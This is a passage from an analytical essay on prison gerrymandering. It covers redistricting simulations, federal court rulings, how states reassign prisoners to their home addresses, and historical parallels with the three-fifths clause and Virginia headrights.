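The number of districts outside the limit depends heavily on how close the mapmakers had already come to it. Illinois has none because its districts started out almost equal, while Texas's districts already differed by nearly as much as the law allows. The change in the gap between the largest and smallest districts is a fairer measure, though it reflects only those two districts on each map. The gap grew in all 11 states, typically by about four percentage points.

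Herzig had a computer draw 5,000 possible new maps for each state from the census counts and another 5,000 from the adjusted counts. In the eight states with enough Black residents living close together to form Black-majority districts, the adjusted maps had 14 more such districts in total, on average, almost six of them in Georgia. In Ohio, none of the maps drawn from the census counts had a Black-majority district inside Columbus, while some of the adjusted maps had two. The five states with enough Latino residents to form Latino-majority districts gained about one in total.

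The Georgia result calls for caution. The biggest county changes on Herzig's map are around 3,300 people, less than 6 percent of a Georgia house district. Shifts of that size could create six new Black majorities only if many districts were already close to half Black. Herzig also acknowledges that the simulations may vary more in Georgia than elsewhere, so chance could account for some of the increase.

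A district can also have a Black majority among its residents but not among its voters. A Black prisoner counted in Columbus in the adjusted data adds to the city's Black population but still can't vote there. Some of the 14 districts could therefore become majority Black without gaining any Black voters. The simulations also ignored every state rule except equal population, so they show possible maps rather than likely ones.

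The change gave Democrats an average of 0.2 more districts per state, and the median gain was zero. Herzig had expected it to help them because they are strong in the cities that prisoners come from. The gain was small partly because the extra people often went to districts that Democrats would have won anyway.

An earlier study by Remster and Kramer, *Shifting Power* (2018), used a similar method for Pennsylvania. They concluded that Philadelphia would probably gain another majority-nonwhite state house district if prisoners were counted at their home addresses. Pennsylvania has since replaced the maps they studied and changed how it counts prisoners.

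### How far the comparison with slavery holds

Critics often compare the practice to the three-fifths clause, and much of the comparison is sound. In both cases, the count includes adults who are held by force and cannot vote, which gives more weight to the votes of people who live near them. Those voters are often of another race. Prisons are disproportionately in white rural areas, while prisoners come disproportionately from Black and Latino city neighborhoods, and almost two-thirds of state prisoners are held at least 100 miles from home. Each prisoner also adds more to the population base than an enslaved person did, because prisoners count in full.

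Imprisonment is legally very different from slavery. Prisoners are nobody's property, most are serving a sentence for a crime, and their children are born free. State prisoners serve less than three years on average, whereas slavery normally lasted for life. These differences matter enormously to prisoners but much less to the count, because someone else takes the bed when a prisoner leaves, and people living near the prison keep their extra voting weight for as long as it stays full.

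Counting prisoners where they are held differs from the three-fifths clause most clearly in who gains. Slaveholders could vote, and they owned the people who added to their state's seats. The state corrections department that controls prisoners has no vote, and the gain goes instead to everyone who lives near the prison, including guards and people who want it closed. Counting prisoners this way also mostly shifts power within a state, whereas the three-fifths clause moved House seats and electoral votes between states.

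The census could count prisoners in their home districts, whereas enslaved people had no other place to be counted, so the best available count for them was zero. A prisoner's home district includes relatives and neighbors who know the same police and schools and who will live alongside him again after his release. Herzig cites a survey that asked Indiana legislators which of two prisoners was more truly a constituent: one held in their district with no other tie to it, or one from their district held elsewhere. All 40 who answered chose the prisoner from their district. The survey was small and the question made the choice easy, but a unanimous answer is still hard to reconcile with the census's practice of counting prisoners where they are held.

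Letting prisoners vote does not by itself fix the problem of counting them at the prison. In Maine and Vermont, people in prison can vote, but they have to do so by absentee ballot from their last home address, while the census counts them at the prison. In a district of 40,000 people that includes 4,000 such prisoners, the other 36,000 would still choose the representative even if every prisoner voted.

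Voting does help prisoners by giving candidates at home some reason to care what they think. But it corrects the districts only if prisoners are counted where they vote. Letting them vote at the prison would also achieve this, but in a ward like Anamosa's, about 1,300 inmates could then have outvoted everyone else and chosen a council member for a town they were not free to enter.

### Two courts, two answers

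Two federal courts decided in 2016 whether local governments may count prisoners as residents when drawing districts. In March, the district judge Mark Walker (2016) ruled against Jefferson County, a rural county in north Florida, in *Calvin v. Jefferson County Board of Commissioners*. The county had five districts and 14,761 people, including 1,157 inmates of a state prison in District 3. Only nine of the inmates had been convicted in the county. The populations of the largest and smallest districts differed by 8.67 percent of the average with the prisoners included, and by 42.63 percent without them.

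Walker's argument runs as follows.

1. Equal districts protect both electoral equality and representational equality.
2. People who cannot vote matter only to representational equality.
3. They matter to it only if the representative's decisions meaningfully affect them, a link that Walker calls a "representational nexus."
4. Prisoners who have neither a vote nor that link give a district no claim to more representation. Packing a large number of them into one district therefore weakens both the votes and the representation of everyone in the others.

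The third step decided the case because the county board had almost no power over life in the prison, where state law determined even where inmates could smoke, and the District 3 members had made no meaningful effort to deal with the inmates. Walker found the map unconstitutional under any theory of what equal districts are for, because neither kind of equality justified it.

Two weeks later the Supreme Court decided *Evenwel*, which let Texas draw districts with equal total populations. A district judge in Rhode Island still followed Walker's reasoning and struck down the ward map of Cranston, where 3,433 inmates of the state prison made up a quarter of Ward Six. Only about 155 of them had lived in Cranston before prison, 18 of them in that ward. In September a federal appeals court reversed the ruling. Judge Sandra Lynch (2016), in *Davidson v. City of Cranston*, held that *Evenwel* makes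 the total census population the constitutional default. States and cities may leave prisoners out but need not. The wards were within 10 percent of each other by the census count, so the residents who sued would have had to show deliberate discrimination, and they had not claimed any.

Lynch added that more than 66,000 of the city's 80,000 residents lived in the wards that were losing out. Council members from those wards held at least five of the nine seats and could change the map whenever they wanted. This argument is convincing in Cranston, where one ward gained at the expense of five, but less so for a state legislature with prisons in many districts, whose members can trade votes to protect their seats.

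Lynch's ruling is the safer reading of precedent. The Supreme Court has never required a representational nexus, and it approved the use of census totals knowing that nearly every state's totals included prisoners. But in *Evenwel* the Court justified counting non-voters partly by the help they get from their representatives, and Walker had asked whether prisoners get any. Lynch did not review the evidence on that point. She also noted that nobody had claimed the census counted the inmates in the wrong place, although the median stay was 99 days for people serving sentences and three days for those awaiting trial.

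Walker's test would not reach far beyond local government in any case. A state legislature writes the criminal law and funds the prisons, so its decisions affect prisoners more than almost anyone else. Enslaved people would also have passed the test, because lawmakers decided whether anyone could sell them, hunt them down or free them. The test depends only on whether a representative has power over someone, not on whether the voters who gain from counting that person want the power used well. Neither ruling therefore helps opponents much in court when the dispute is over state house districts, and they have had to turn to legislatures and redistricting commissions.

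## How states assign prisoners to their home addresses

Legislatures have been more willing than courts to change where prisoners are counted. Maryland and New York did so for the districts they drew after the 2010 census, and eleven more states joined them after the 2020 census. These states use a method called reallocation, which counts prisoners at their home addresses instead of the prison in the data used for redistricting. Reallocation does not change the official census or each state's number of House seats.

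### From prison records to a new map

The procedure, which Redistricting Data Hub's *Statewide Prison Gerrymandering Reforms in the 2021 Redistricting Cycle* (2023) compares across the states, has five main steps.

1. The state prison agency lists everyone it held on Census Day, with each person's last address before prison.
2. Redistricting staff clean the list. They correct misspelled streets and set aside entries that are blank, give only a post office box or are in another state.
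3. They geocode the remaining addresses, which means matching each one to a census block, the smallest area for which the Census Bureau publishes counts.
4. For each match, they subtract one person from the prison's block and add one to the home block.
5. The state publishes the adjusted data, and mapmakers use it instead of the census file.

Geocoding can take a lot of manual work. Wessler and Kajstura (2024), in *States were incredibly successful at reallocating incarcerated people to their home addresses*, describe how New York did it. Staff ran the addresses through Google's mapping software, turned the coordinates back into addresses, and compared these with the originals. They looked up addresses that failed this check in street-level photographs, and used a Cornell University database for trailer parks and apartment complexes that the photographs didn't show clearly. They placed 39,027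 of the 42,492 people in state prisons.

The fourth step works only if the census has the right number of people in the right block. If the census put a prison in the wrong place, the state may subtract prisoners from a block that never included them. The Census Bureau plans to keep publishing prison counts for each block and to expand its geocoding tool. But according to Kajstura, it has dropped prisons and jails from its 2026 test for the next census.

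### Prisoners whom a state cannot send home

Some prisoners have no usable address on file, and others come from another state, where the reallocating state cannot add them to a district. Nine of the thirteen states had policies that covered federal prisoners, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons gave their addresses to none of those states. It told New Jersey that the request did not qualify because it was not for law enforcement.

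States either count these people at the prison or exclude them from every district. Some states say they count them "at large," as residents of the state with no particular address, which has the same effect on districts as excluding them. The table combines the two reviews and uses the states' published totals where the reviews disagree. Rhode Island is missing because it did not publish its adjusted data.

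| Prisoners | Left at the prison | Taken out of every district |
|---|---|---|
| No usable address | Colorado, Delaware, Maryland, Nevada, Pennsylvania, Virginia, Washington | California, Connecticut, Montana, New Jersey, New York |
| Home in another state | Colorado, Nevada, Pennsylvania, Virginia, Washington | California, Connecticut, Delaware, Maryland, Montana, New Jersey, New York |
| In federal prison | Colorado, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Virginia, Washington | California, Connecticut, New Jersey, New York |

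A few states also treat long sentences differently. Connecticut kept ten people serving life without parole in the prison's count. Rhode Island reassigned only people who were awaiting sentence or had less than two years left to serve, which was 41 percent of those in its custody. Pennsylvania also chose not to reassign some prisoners. The reason for such exceptions is that a prisoner with thirty years to serve will not be living at his old address while the map is in use. But he has no more connection to the prison's district than a prisoner with one year to serve. If his tie to home is too weak to matter, counting him in no district makes more sense than counting him at the prison.

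Wessler and Kajstura, who work for a group that campaigns for reallocation, report that nine of the ten states with published methods placed at least 80 percent of the people who met the state's criteria. These success rates are hard to compare. Montana's rate is 96 percent and Maryland's is 85 percent, but Montana's excludes 1,389 prisoners with no address on file, while Maryland's includes such prisoners and counts them as not placed. If Montana's rate excluded only prisoners from other states, as Maryland's does, it would be about 46 percent.

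Better address records would help states assign prisoners to their home addresses more than better software would. Colorado now requires its prison agency to record a full street address for everyone who enters custody, according to the law's text, as reprinted by Redistricting Data Hub.

### Moving prisoners or leaving them out

A simpler option is to remove prisoners from the population base without counting them anywhere else. Herzig objects that this does not restore the political power that prisoners' home communities lose. Whether that is a flaw depends on whose representation the district map should equalize.

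Suppose a state has ten districts and 400,000 people, including 4,000 prisoners, all held in one district. Half of the prisoners come from each of two city districts. The table shows how many free residents each district has after mapmakers equalize the districts' counted populations.

| Method | Prison district | Each home district | Each of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census count | 36,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
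| Removal | 39,600 | 39,600 | 39,600 |
| Reallocation | 40,000 | 38,000 | 40,000 |

Removal gives every free resident the same weight, so it is the better method if that is the only aim. Reallocation takes away the prison district's advantage but gives the home districts a smaller one, because their 38,000 free residents have the representation of 40,000 people. Reallocation is better if prisoners should still count as constituents.

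For local governments, it matters less whether prisoners are assigned to their home addresses or left out of the count. In Jefferson County, Florida, almost none of the inmates had been convicted locally, so choosing to leave them all out would have made almost no difference to the populations of the county's other districts. *Fourteen states ripe for prison gerrymandering reform* (Kajstura, 2025) reports that more than 200 local governments have acted on their own. Some ignore the prison population or cut a hole in the map around the prison. Others give the prison's district extra people to match the number of inmates, or divide the inmates equally among all the districts.

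### Which states have acted

By February 2026, nineteen states had taken some action to count prisoners at their home addresses, according to Herzig. Sixteen of them have done so for state legislative districts or will do so after the 2030 census.

- **Used after the 2020 census:** California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Maryland, Montana, Nevada, New Jersey, New York, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Virginia and Washington.
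- **Starting after the 2030 census:** Illinois, Maine and Minnesota.
- **More limited steps:** Massachusetts, Michigan and Tennessee, none of which produced a statewide adjusted dataset after 2020.

Ten of the sixteen states also use the adjusted data for congressional districts. In November 2026, Kajstura estimated that nearly half of Americans live in a place that has acted. The sixteen states had only about 42 percent of the country's population in 2020, so her figure seems to include places with partial reforms. The share could fall, because Pennsylvania and Rhode Island acted through their redistricting commissions and no law requires them to do it again. The other fourteen states have about 38 percent of the population.

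### What changed in Maryland and Pennsylvania

After the 2020 census, the twelve states that published adjusted data removed about 348,000 people from the count at prisons. They added 314,000 of them to their home blocks and did not count the other 34,000 in any district. Nearly 40 percent of the people locked up in those states were still counted where they were held, mostly because the states did not reassign people in local jails.

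Counting prisoners where they were held weakened a voting rights settlement in Maryland. Somerset County created a majority-Black district in the 1980s to settle a lawsuit, but many of the district's Black residents were inmates of a state prison and could not vote. The district did not elect a Black candidate until 2010, the year Maryland passed its law to count prisoners at their home addresses.

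After the 2020 census, Maryland found 19,802 people in its state prisons. It removed 1,821 from the count because they came from other states, counted about 15,240 in their home census blocks, and counted most of the others at the prison because they had no usable address. The state's total fell by exactly 1,821, so federal prisoners must have stayed in the count, although Redistricting Data Hub lists Maryland as removing them too.

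The largest effects were in places like Allegany County, in western Maryland, which has two state prisons and a federal one. The census blocks with prisons were 72 percent Black, and the rest of the county was 5 percent. Reallocation took 2,359 people out of the prison blocks and added 105 elsewhere in the county. State House District 1B, which lies inside the county, had 47,008 people by the census count, 7 percent above the average district. With the adjusted data it had 44,733, 2 percent above. Districts are usually limited to 5 percent above the average, so the adjustment let mapmakers include more free residents in the district than the census count would have allowed.

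Pennsylvania reassigned 26,819 people, about 61 percent of its state prisoners, to their home addresses but did not publish its method. A group of neighborhoods in north and central Philadelphia gained 692 people, about 1 percent of the population of a state house district. Nearly all of them were Black. State Senate District 3, which includes some of those neighborhoods, gained 1,790 people and went from 0.8 to 1.5 percent above the average population. Neither change would be enough to force a new map.

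Pennsylvania did not use the adjusted data to draw its congressional districts. By the census count, the districts differ by no more than two people, but if prisoners were counted at their home addresses, District 3 in Philadelphia would have 7,818 more people than the rural District 15.

Redistricting Data Hub also measured each state's new legislative maps against the original census. In seven states, at least one map would have exceeded the usual 10 percent limit on the population gap between the largest and smallest districts. The adjustment was therefore large enough to affect which maps were acceptable. Without it, those states would not necessarily have had illegal maps, because mapmakers using the census figures would have drawn different lines.

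### Fletcher v. Lamone

Nine Black residents of Maryland soon challenged the state's law in a suit that also sought a third majority-Black congressional district. They argued that a state must use census figures exactly as published, because the Supreme Court had called the census the best population data available. Niemeyer (2011) rejected this argument in *Fletcher v. Lamone*, writing for a panel of three federal judges. He read earlier cases as requiring states to start from the census but allowing systematic, well-documented corrections. Maryland had followed a written procedure to look for every state prisoner's last address, and its corrections changed each congressional district's population by less than 1 percent.

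The plaintiffs also said that if Maryland was going to count prisoners at their home addresses, it should have done the same for students and soldiers. Niemeyer answered that students and soldiers can vote and take part in local life. He responded to the objection that most prisoners do not return to their old address by saying that at least some return to their old communities, and that "some correction is better than no correction."

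That reply is sound for a prisoner whose old address is in roughly the right part of the state, because moving him makes both districts' counts more accurate. It is weaker for the 1,321 prisoners from other states, whom Maryland left out of its districts but who still counted toward its seats in the House. In 1982, a federal court rejected a larger exclusion by Hawaii, which had left out its entire military population after those residents helped the state qualify for two House seats. Niemeyer noted that Hawaii had not tried to assign its military residents individually, and that its districts were still unequal after it removed them.

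About 71 percent of the excluded prisoners were Black, but the judges found no evidence that Maryland had meant to discriminate. Civil rights groups had spent years working for the law. The Supreme Court affirmed the decision in June 2012 without an opinion, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Fletcher v. Lamone*. The affirmance upheld the result but did not necessarily endorse Niemeyer's reasoning.

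### Costs, bad data and funding

Prison towns provide services to the prisons, and some gave land or tax breaks to attract them. Emery and Royer add that most of the prison jobs went to people who live elsewhere. These towns may deserve compensation, but extra voting weight is a poor way to provide it. It goes to everyone in the district, including people in towns that have no prison, and it does not fund services such as ambulances. Many prison towns seem to agree, since most of the local governments that have stopped counting prisoners are in rural counties with prisons.

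The addresses are often old or incomplete, as critics say. The Prison Policy Initiative compared the home addresses that prisoners reported with the places where people were on probation or parole, and found that the two were spread across cities and towns in similar proportions. This does not show that each person returned to the same house, but an address that is a few streets out of date will usually still be in the right district, or at least the right city.

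When a state reassigns prisoners to their home addresses, there is little reason to fear a loss of funding. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Could a Recount of Prisoners Affect Elections?* (2012) notes that most federal grants go to whole states according to their population. Reallocation also does not change the official census, so formulas that use census figures give the same results. If the Census Bureau itself counted prisoners at home, those figures would change, and some money could move between states or towns.

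### The federal bill

Only the Census Bureau can count prisoners at home addresses in another state. According to the Prison Policy Initiative's *Federal Census policy breaks Kansas’ democracy*, one Kansas state house district includes 1,724 federal prisoners at Leavenworth, only about 12 of whom are likely to be from Kansas. The state could remove the others from the district, but it could not add them to districts in Missouri or Texas.

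In February 2026, Representative Deborah Ross of North Carolina and three other Democrats reintroduced the *End Prison Gerrymandering Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), which would require the Census Bureau, starting in 2030, to assign everyone in a prison, jail or youth detention center to their "last usual place of residence before incarceration." States would have to use that residence when they draw congressional districts. Because the bill would change the census itself, it would also affect how many House seats each state gets, though probably not by much.

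The bill does not set a rule for people whose last residence is unknown, so the Bureau would face the same problem as the states. In March the bill had 11 cosponsors, all Democrats, and was before two House committees, according to The Census Project's *The End Prison Gerrymandering Act* (2026). It will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027. Under the rule it proposed in September, the Bureau would keep counting prisoners where they are held.

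### Whether neighbors at home are better proxies

In most states, reallocation moves the extra voting weight from one group of free people to another. It does not give prisoners a vote. A prisoner from Philadelphia adds to the weight of Philadelphia voters, who may use it however they like.

Voters in a prisoner's home district are probably better proxies for the prisoner than voters near the prison. Many of them will live near the prisoner again, and their legislators also do more for prisoners than legislators from the prison's district do. The Brennan Center for Justice quotes a Philadelphia representative who said her office was still doing casework for prisoners held elsewhere, and reports that a Houston representative had one staff member just for such requests. It also lists 25 states where, by law or constitution, going to prison does not change a person's residence. Some of them,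 including Texas and Wyoming, still count prisoners at the prison when they draw districts.

By Dulany's test, voters at home also have less to gain from the harm, because they do not depend on the prison for jobs. But their interests can still conflict with the prisoner's. His neighbors may include his victim and people who fear his release and want him to serve his full sentence. A home district can also include wealthy areas where few people know anyone in prison. The evidence about casework does not show that legislators vote differently on prison policy once prisoners are counted in their districts.

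Home neighbors are therefore probably better proxies, but they gain slightly from the prisoner's lack of a vote. When a state imprisons a man and takes away his vote, his home district's adjusted count stays the same but it has one fewer voter, so each remaining vote there carries slightly more weight.

Letting prisoners vote from home would remove that gain. Maine already lets them do so, and under a new law it will also count them at home when it draws districts after the 2030 census. It will then be the first state where prisoners can vote in the district where they are counted. Vermont also lets prisoners vote from home but has no such law yet.

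## Whether counting controlled people led controllers to seek more of them

Gouverneur Morris warned the Constitutional Convention that counting enslaved people would lead the southern states to import more of them. Critics of prison gerrymandering similarly fear that communities that gain representation from prisoners will want to keep their prisons full. Both warnings assume that people with enough control to affect the size of these populations value the extra representation enough to act on it.

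### What one more person is worth

Let w be what an extra person earns a controller in a year, and c the yearly cost of acquiring, feeding and guarding that person. As before, k is the fraction of each person that goes into the count, and v is the yearly value of one seat to the voters who share it. If a seat takes R counted people and the controller gets a share a of its benefits, adding the person pays when

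w + a × k × v/R > c

The count changes the controller's decision only when the value of a person's work, w, is less than the cost of adding them, c, and the extra term from the count makes up the difference. If w covers c, the controller would have added the person anyway.

In the 1790s, each enslaved person counted as three-fifths of a person and each House seat represented 33,000 people, so adding one seat took 55,000 enslaved people. A planter who held 100 people added 60 to the state's count, less than 0.2 percent of a seat, and shared that gain with every voter in the state. A Massachusetts opponent of the Constitution, in an essay reprinted by the University of Chicago Press, calculated that a state with equal numbers of Black and white residents would get eight representatives for the same number of freemen that got Massachusetts five. Freemen who held no one in slavery would also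 benefit from the three extra seats.

Suppose a seat was worth $1 million a year to a state's free residents. That is a generous estimate, since the whole federal government spent less than $10 million in most years at the time. Counting one more enslaved person would then have brought those residents about $18 a year in total. If 50,000 households shared this equally, the household that bought the person would have gained less than a twentieth of a cent a year.

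The gain also came late. The census took place every ten years, and the reapportioned House first met more than two years after it, so an enslaved person imported just after the 1790 census added nothing to a state's seats until 1803. No one could tell in advance which purchases would gain a state a seat, because Congress chose the ratio after it had seen the count.

A planter therefore had no reason to buy anyone just to raise the count. A legislature or party might have had such a motive, because its members cared about whole seats and it could open a port to tens of thousands of captives or create a new state.

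Colonial Virginia gave land to whoever paid for a settler's passage, so the person who brought in settlers got the reward. The incentive seems different with prisoners, because the modern census counts them in the district around the prison, and the benefit goes to that district rather than to whoever imprisoned them.

| Case | Reward for one more person | Who gets it | Who pays for the person | Longest wait |
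|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enslaved people, 1790s | 1/55,000 of a U.S. House seat | All the state's voters | The owner | About 12 years |
| Settlers in Virginia, 1600s | 50 acres of land | Whoever paid the passage, or a buyer of the claim | The same person | Three years on paper |
| Prisoners today | 1/40,000 of a typical state house district | Voters near the prison | The state | About 12 years |

Controllers had other reasons to want more people under their control, mainly the value of those people's labor or the jobs that guarding them provided. Evidence shows that counting these people had an effect only if it can separate that effect from the other motives. If counting explains the facts no better than those motives do, its influence is at most plausible.

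### Slave imports before and after 1803

In July 1787 Morris said he opposed the three-fifths count because he could never agree to encourage the slave trade by giving states representation for the people it brought. In August Rufus King complained that the draft constitution let states import slaves without limit and then count them, according to the debates collected by Teaching American History. King wanted either to leave slaves out of the count or to tax the exports they produced.

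South Carolina is the best test of Morris's prediction, since its delegates were among the slave trade's strongest defenders. Yet its legislature had banned slave imports two months before the Convention met. Butler (2018), in *The End of the Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade*, explains that the ban was part of a debt law meant to prevent an economic collapse after the Revolutionary War. The legislature kept renewing the ban until 1803.

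South Carolina's ban on importing enslaved people was in force for the censuses of both 1790 and 1800, when each imported person would have added three-fifths of a person to the state's apportionment base. North Carolina banned the trade in 1794 and Georgia in 1798, so by the end of the century no state allowed it. For most of the three-fifths clause's first fifteen years, any encouragement it gave to imports was too weak to keep South Carolina's port open.

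South Carolina reopened the slave trade on December 17, 1803. Concannon Smith's *The Black Vomit in Charleston* gives a high estimate of about 75,000 people brought in before the federal ban took effect in 1808, nearly a fifth of all captives brought to North America. The political gain was small, though Morris might have seen these imports as proof that the three-fifths clause encouraged the trade. Even if all 75,000 had lived until the next census, the clause would have added only 45,000 to the apportionment count, or about 1.3 seats in a House of more than 180.

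South Carolina itself would not have received even that. Butler writes that almost all of the newly enslaved people had moved west by the end of 1808. Morgan (2025), in *Final Controversies over the US Slave Trade, 1803–1807*, likewise describes Charleston as a depot that could supply New Orleans and Natchez. Both towns were in territories, which had no voting members of Congress. Louisiana became a state in 1812 and Mississippi in 1817.

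Butler attributes the reopening to economic changes. The cotton gin had made cotton very profitable, and the United States had acquired the Mississippi Territory in 1798 and Louisiana in 1803, so planters had far more good cotton land than they had workers to farm. By 1810 the country exported more than 93 million pounds of cotton a year, according to the Searchable Museum's *Codifying Slavery*. These changes also explain the timing, which the three-fifths clause cannot, because it had not changed since 1789.

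Shugerman (2002), in *The Louisiana purchase and South Carolina's reopening of the slave trade*, offers a more political explanation. The paper agrees that the purchase of Louisiana drove the decision, but argues that the state's politicians gave up immediate financial and electoral interests for more distant benefits to the South. Those benefits could have included slave states in the West, with their seats in Congress. If so, the three-fifths count is a plausible motive for a few leaders who thought about the whole South, but it would still have been a minor one, since they could also expect decades of cotton profits.

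In 1807 the House voted 113 to 5 to ban the import of enslaved people, so dozens of southern members must have voted to give up the chance to bring in more. Many owners had a financial reason to support a ban, since new captives would lower the value of the people they already held. In an 1859 speech printed in *The Writings of Sam Houston, Volume VII*, the Texas politician Sam Houston warned slaveholders that reopening the trade would reduce the value of their "present stock of negroes." That loss would have far outweighed any owner's share of a House seat.

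Attitudes toward the slave trade between states also went against the incentive to gain seats. An article on the History News Network describes whites in the upper South who hoped to make their states whiter by selling enslaved people to the lower South, while legislatures in the lower South tried to restrict the inflow. For every 1,000 people sold to another state, 600 moved from the selling state's apportionment count to the buying state's. If seats had been the main concern, Virginia would have discouraged the sales and the lower South would have welcomed them.

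There is no evidence that owners bought people to increase their state's representation, and the evidence on state import policy mostly suggests that states did not seek more enslaved people for that reason either. The enslaved population kept growing after 1808 mainly through births, which enriched owners whether or not the children counted toward apportionment.

### The plan to import representation in 1858

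Some southerners later made the argument that Morris had predicted. Leonidas Spratt, a Charleston newspaper editor, wanted to reopen the African slave trade and put political power first among his reasons. He wrote in *The Foreign Slave Trade* (1858) that every 50,000 imported slaves would add 30,000 to the South's count for representation in Congress. In a speech to the South Carolina legislature, he blamed the 1808 ban for the South's decline in Congress, arguing that five million foreigners had since come to the North while no slaves had come to the South.

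The plan would have required millions of captives. A House seat stood for more than 90,000 counted people in the 1850s, so 50,000 captives, counted at three-fifths, would have added only about a third of a seat. Spratt put the North's population at 16 million and the South's at 10 million, including 4 million enslaved people, so the South's three-fifths count was 8.4 million. To match the North's count, the South would have had to import about 12.7 million people. In the speech, Spratt put the number of Africans ever brought to the country at 400,000.

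Spratt answered that four million slaves supported six million white people, so each new slave would make room for one and a half more white residents, who counted in full. Even at that ratio, the South would need about 3.6 million captives, nine times as many as the country had ever imported.

Much of the pamphlet is about money. Spratt blamed the end of the slave trade for the ruined mansions around Charleston, where land had fallen from $50 an acre to less than $5, and promised that cheap labor would raise land values again. In the speech, he also feared that white workers who could not afford slaves would vote to push slaves out of the trades. He hoped that cheaper slaves would turn those workers into slaveholders.

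Spratt is good evidence that a politician could want more enslaved people in order to gain representation, but the plan failed. When the seceding states wrote a constitution in 1861, they kept the three-fifths count and banned imports from Africa, even though a Confederate state that imported people could have gained seats at its neighbors' expense. The ban also protected the market of the slave-selling states of the upper South, which the Confederacy wanted as members. Spratt promptly criticized the provisional version of the constitution in *The Philosophy of Secession*.

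### New slave states

Congress could also increase the number of slave states, and there is much better evidence that politicians were counting seats when they considered this. After the purchase of Louisiana, the Boston Federalist George Cabot complained that New England's influence was bound to shrink if the three-fifths count applied in the new states. Rael describes a proposal by William Ely, a Massachusetts Federalist, to abolish the clause by constitutional amendment. Rosin notes that John Quincy Adams argued for the same change under a pen name in 1804. Congress did not take up the proposal. Rael adds that southern politicians also understood the advantage and expected slavery's westward spread to increase it.

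The three-fifths count was only a small part of what a new slave state brought, however, since each new state also had two senators. In 1820 Missouri had about 66,600 people, of whom about 10,200 were enslaved. The three-fifths count gave it a base of about 62,500, enough for one House seat at the ratio of one per 40,000. Its free population of about 56,400 was also enough for one seat, so the clause gave Missouri no extra representation when it joined the Union.

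Moving enslaved people west did not increase the South's total count either. A planter who took 100 enslaved people from Virginia to Missouri subtracted 60 from one slave state's count and added 60 to another's. The South gained because Missouri's free settlers and two senators would now probably side with the slave states. The count mattered more in cotton states such as Mississippi, where enslaved people eventually outnumbered free ones, but many of them came from older slave states, which could no longer count them.

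By 1858 the free states had 32 senators and 144 representatives, compared with the slave states' 30 and 90, according to *Freedom in Kansas*, a speech by the antislavery senator William Seward of New York. Because the slave states could not win a majority in the House, their best hope was the Senate, where enslaved people did not add to a state's seats.

Spratt claimed that 10,000 slaves would have won Kansas where 10,000 masters had failed. Under the three-fifths clause, they would have added only 6,000 to the count, about a fifteenth of a House seat. But Spratt expected their presence to change the settlers' interests. At $150 each, he wrote, even opponents of slavery in Kansas would have bought a slave and then defended slavery.

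The evidence shows that both the North and the South wanted new states for power in Congress. The three-fifths count plausibly made slave states a little more attractive to the South, but the Senate gave southerners a stronger reason to want them, and planters would have moved west for the cotton land anyway.

### Virginia's reward of fifty acres

Colonial Virginia rewarded people much more directly for adding to its population. From 1618 it gave a claim to fifty acres, called a headright, to anyone who paid for a person's passage to the colony, including their own. The person who brought a servant or a slave received the land individually, whereas a whole state shared any added representation.

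To collect the land, a claimant swore to a county court that he had brought the named people into the colony. The court issued a certificate, the colony's secretary turned it into a right to land, a surveyor marked out the acres, and the governor's office issued the title. Claimants could sell the certificates, so the person who got the land had often imported nobody.

It is hard to show that headrights brought many more people to Virginia. *Headrights*, a study by the genealogy site Genfiles, compared court certificates with land titles and found that Virginians never used more than half of the certificates to claim land. Passage from England cost about £6 in the mid-1600s, and equipping a servant roughly doubled that. By the 1690s people could buy a right to fifty acres for one to five shillings. At five shillings, the right was worth about 2 percent of the £12 spent on bringing someone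 over. Importers made their money from the tobacco the servants grew.

The reward may have mattered more in the first years, when the colony had little else to offer, and to people deciding whether to pay for their own passage. But even a private reward had little effect on decisions when it was so much smaller than the cost.

Events after 1699 support the same conclusion. That year the governor and council stopped giving headrights for enslaved Africans, but planters bought far more enslaved Africans in the following decades than they had before. This was partly because supply grew after Parliament opened the English slave trade to all English merchants in 1698. Losing the fifty-acre headright evidently did not stop planters who wanted workers for their tobacco fields.

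The headright did give people a reason to invent arrivals, because a false name cost almost nothing. No one checked the lists properly. A ship's captain could claim the sailors as well as the passengers, and a merchant and a planter could each claim the same servant. Some people claimed land every time they returned from a trip, and one name was used to claim land six times.

Officials also took part in the fraud. Clerks in the secretary's office could create rights from names alone, without any immigrants. When the Board of Trade in London investigated in 1696, the former governor Francis Nicholson testified that the clerks commonly sold these rights, and another report called the office a "mint" of them.

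The scale of the fraud is less certain. Genfiles found only a few duplicate names in the records of two counties, and some of the testimony was hearsay from officials who wanted to reform the system. The Library of Virginia's *Headrights* says fraud and the sale of certificates led to a few merchants, shippers and speculators gathering large tracts instead of many settlers getting small ones, which the colony may not have intended.

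The evidence shows that the reward led to false claims. It may also have increased the number of people brought to Virginia, but probably not by much. Madison's fear in Federalist 54 that states would overstate their populations fits Virginia's experience better than Morris's fear that they would import more people. Federal marshals ran the later census, and no private person could use an entry on its forms to claim property.

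### Why towns sought prisons

Prisoners count toward their state's total wherever in the state they are held, so a state gains no House seats by imprisoning more of its own residents. Any incentive the count creates affects where prisons are located and whether they close, and it applies to people who live near them.

Until the 1970s most prisons were in metropolitan areas. Rural communities then built hundreds of new ones in the 1980s and 1990s, according to *How rural prison economies impede bipartisan efforts to end mass incarceration* (Thorpe 2015). Farming, logging and mining had declined, land was cheap, and towns competed for prisons, hoping for construction work and steady jobs. *Punishment is Purple*, a national study of prison building, found that racial and economic disadvantage predicted which towns got prisons. States were also more likely to build prisons when Democrats were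 strong in the legislature, so one party alone was not responsible for the boom.

The poverty of the towns that sought prisons suggests that they wanted jobs rather than representation, which is just as useful to a prosperous town. Counting prisoners also gives a town no extra weight on its own council, because the ward with the prison gains at the other wards' expense. Many rural governments with prisons have chosen to leave prisoners out of their local district maps, which would be odd if they had sought the prisons in order to count the prisoners.

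Thorpe mentions public money as another reason to want a larger census count, but that reward is smaller than people often think. Many federal programs use census figures, but Prisoners of the Census, a site that campaigns against prison gerrymandering, points out that they distribute money by complicated formulas rather than paying a fixed sum per person. A town might still seek a prison because its leaders overestimated the reward. But there is no evidence that towns sought prisons to gain representation, and jobs explain their behavior well.

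### How legislators from prison districts vote

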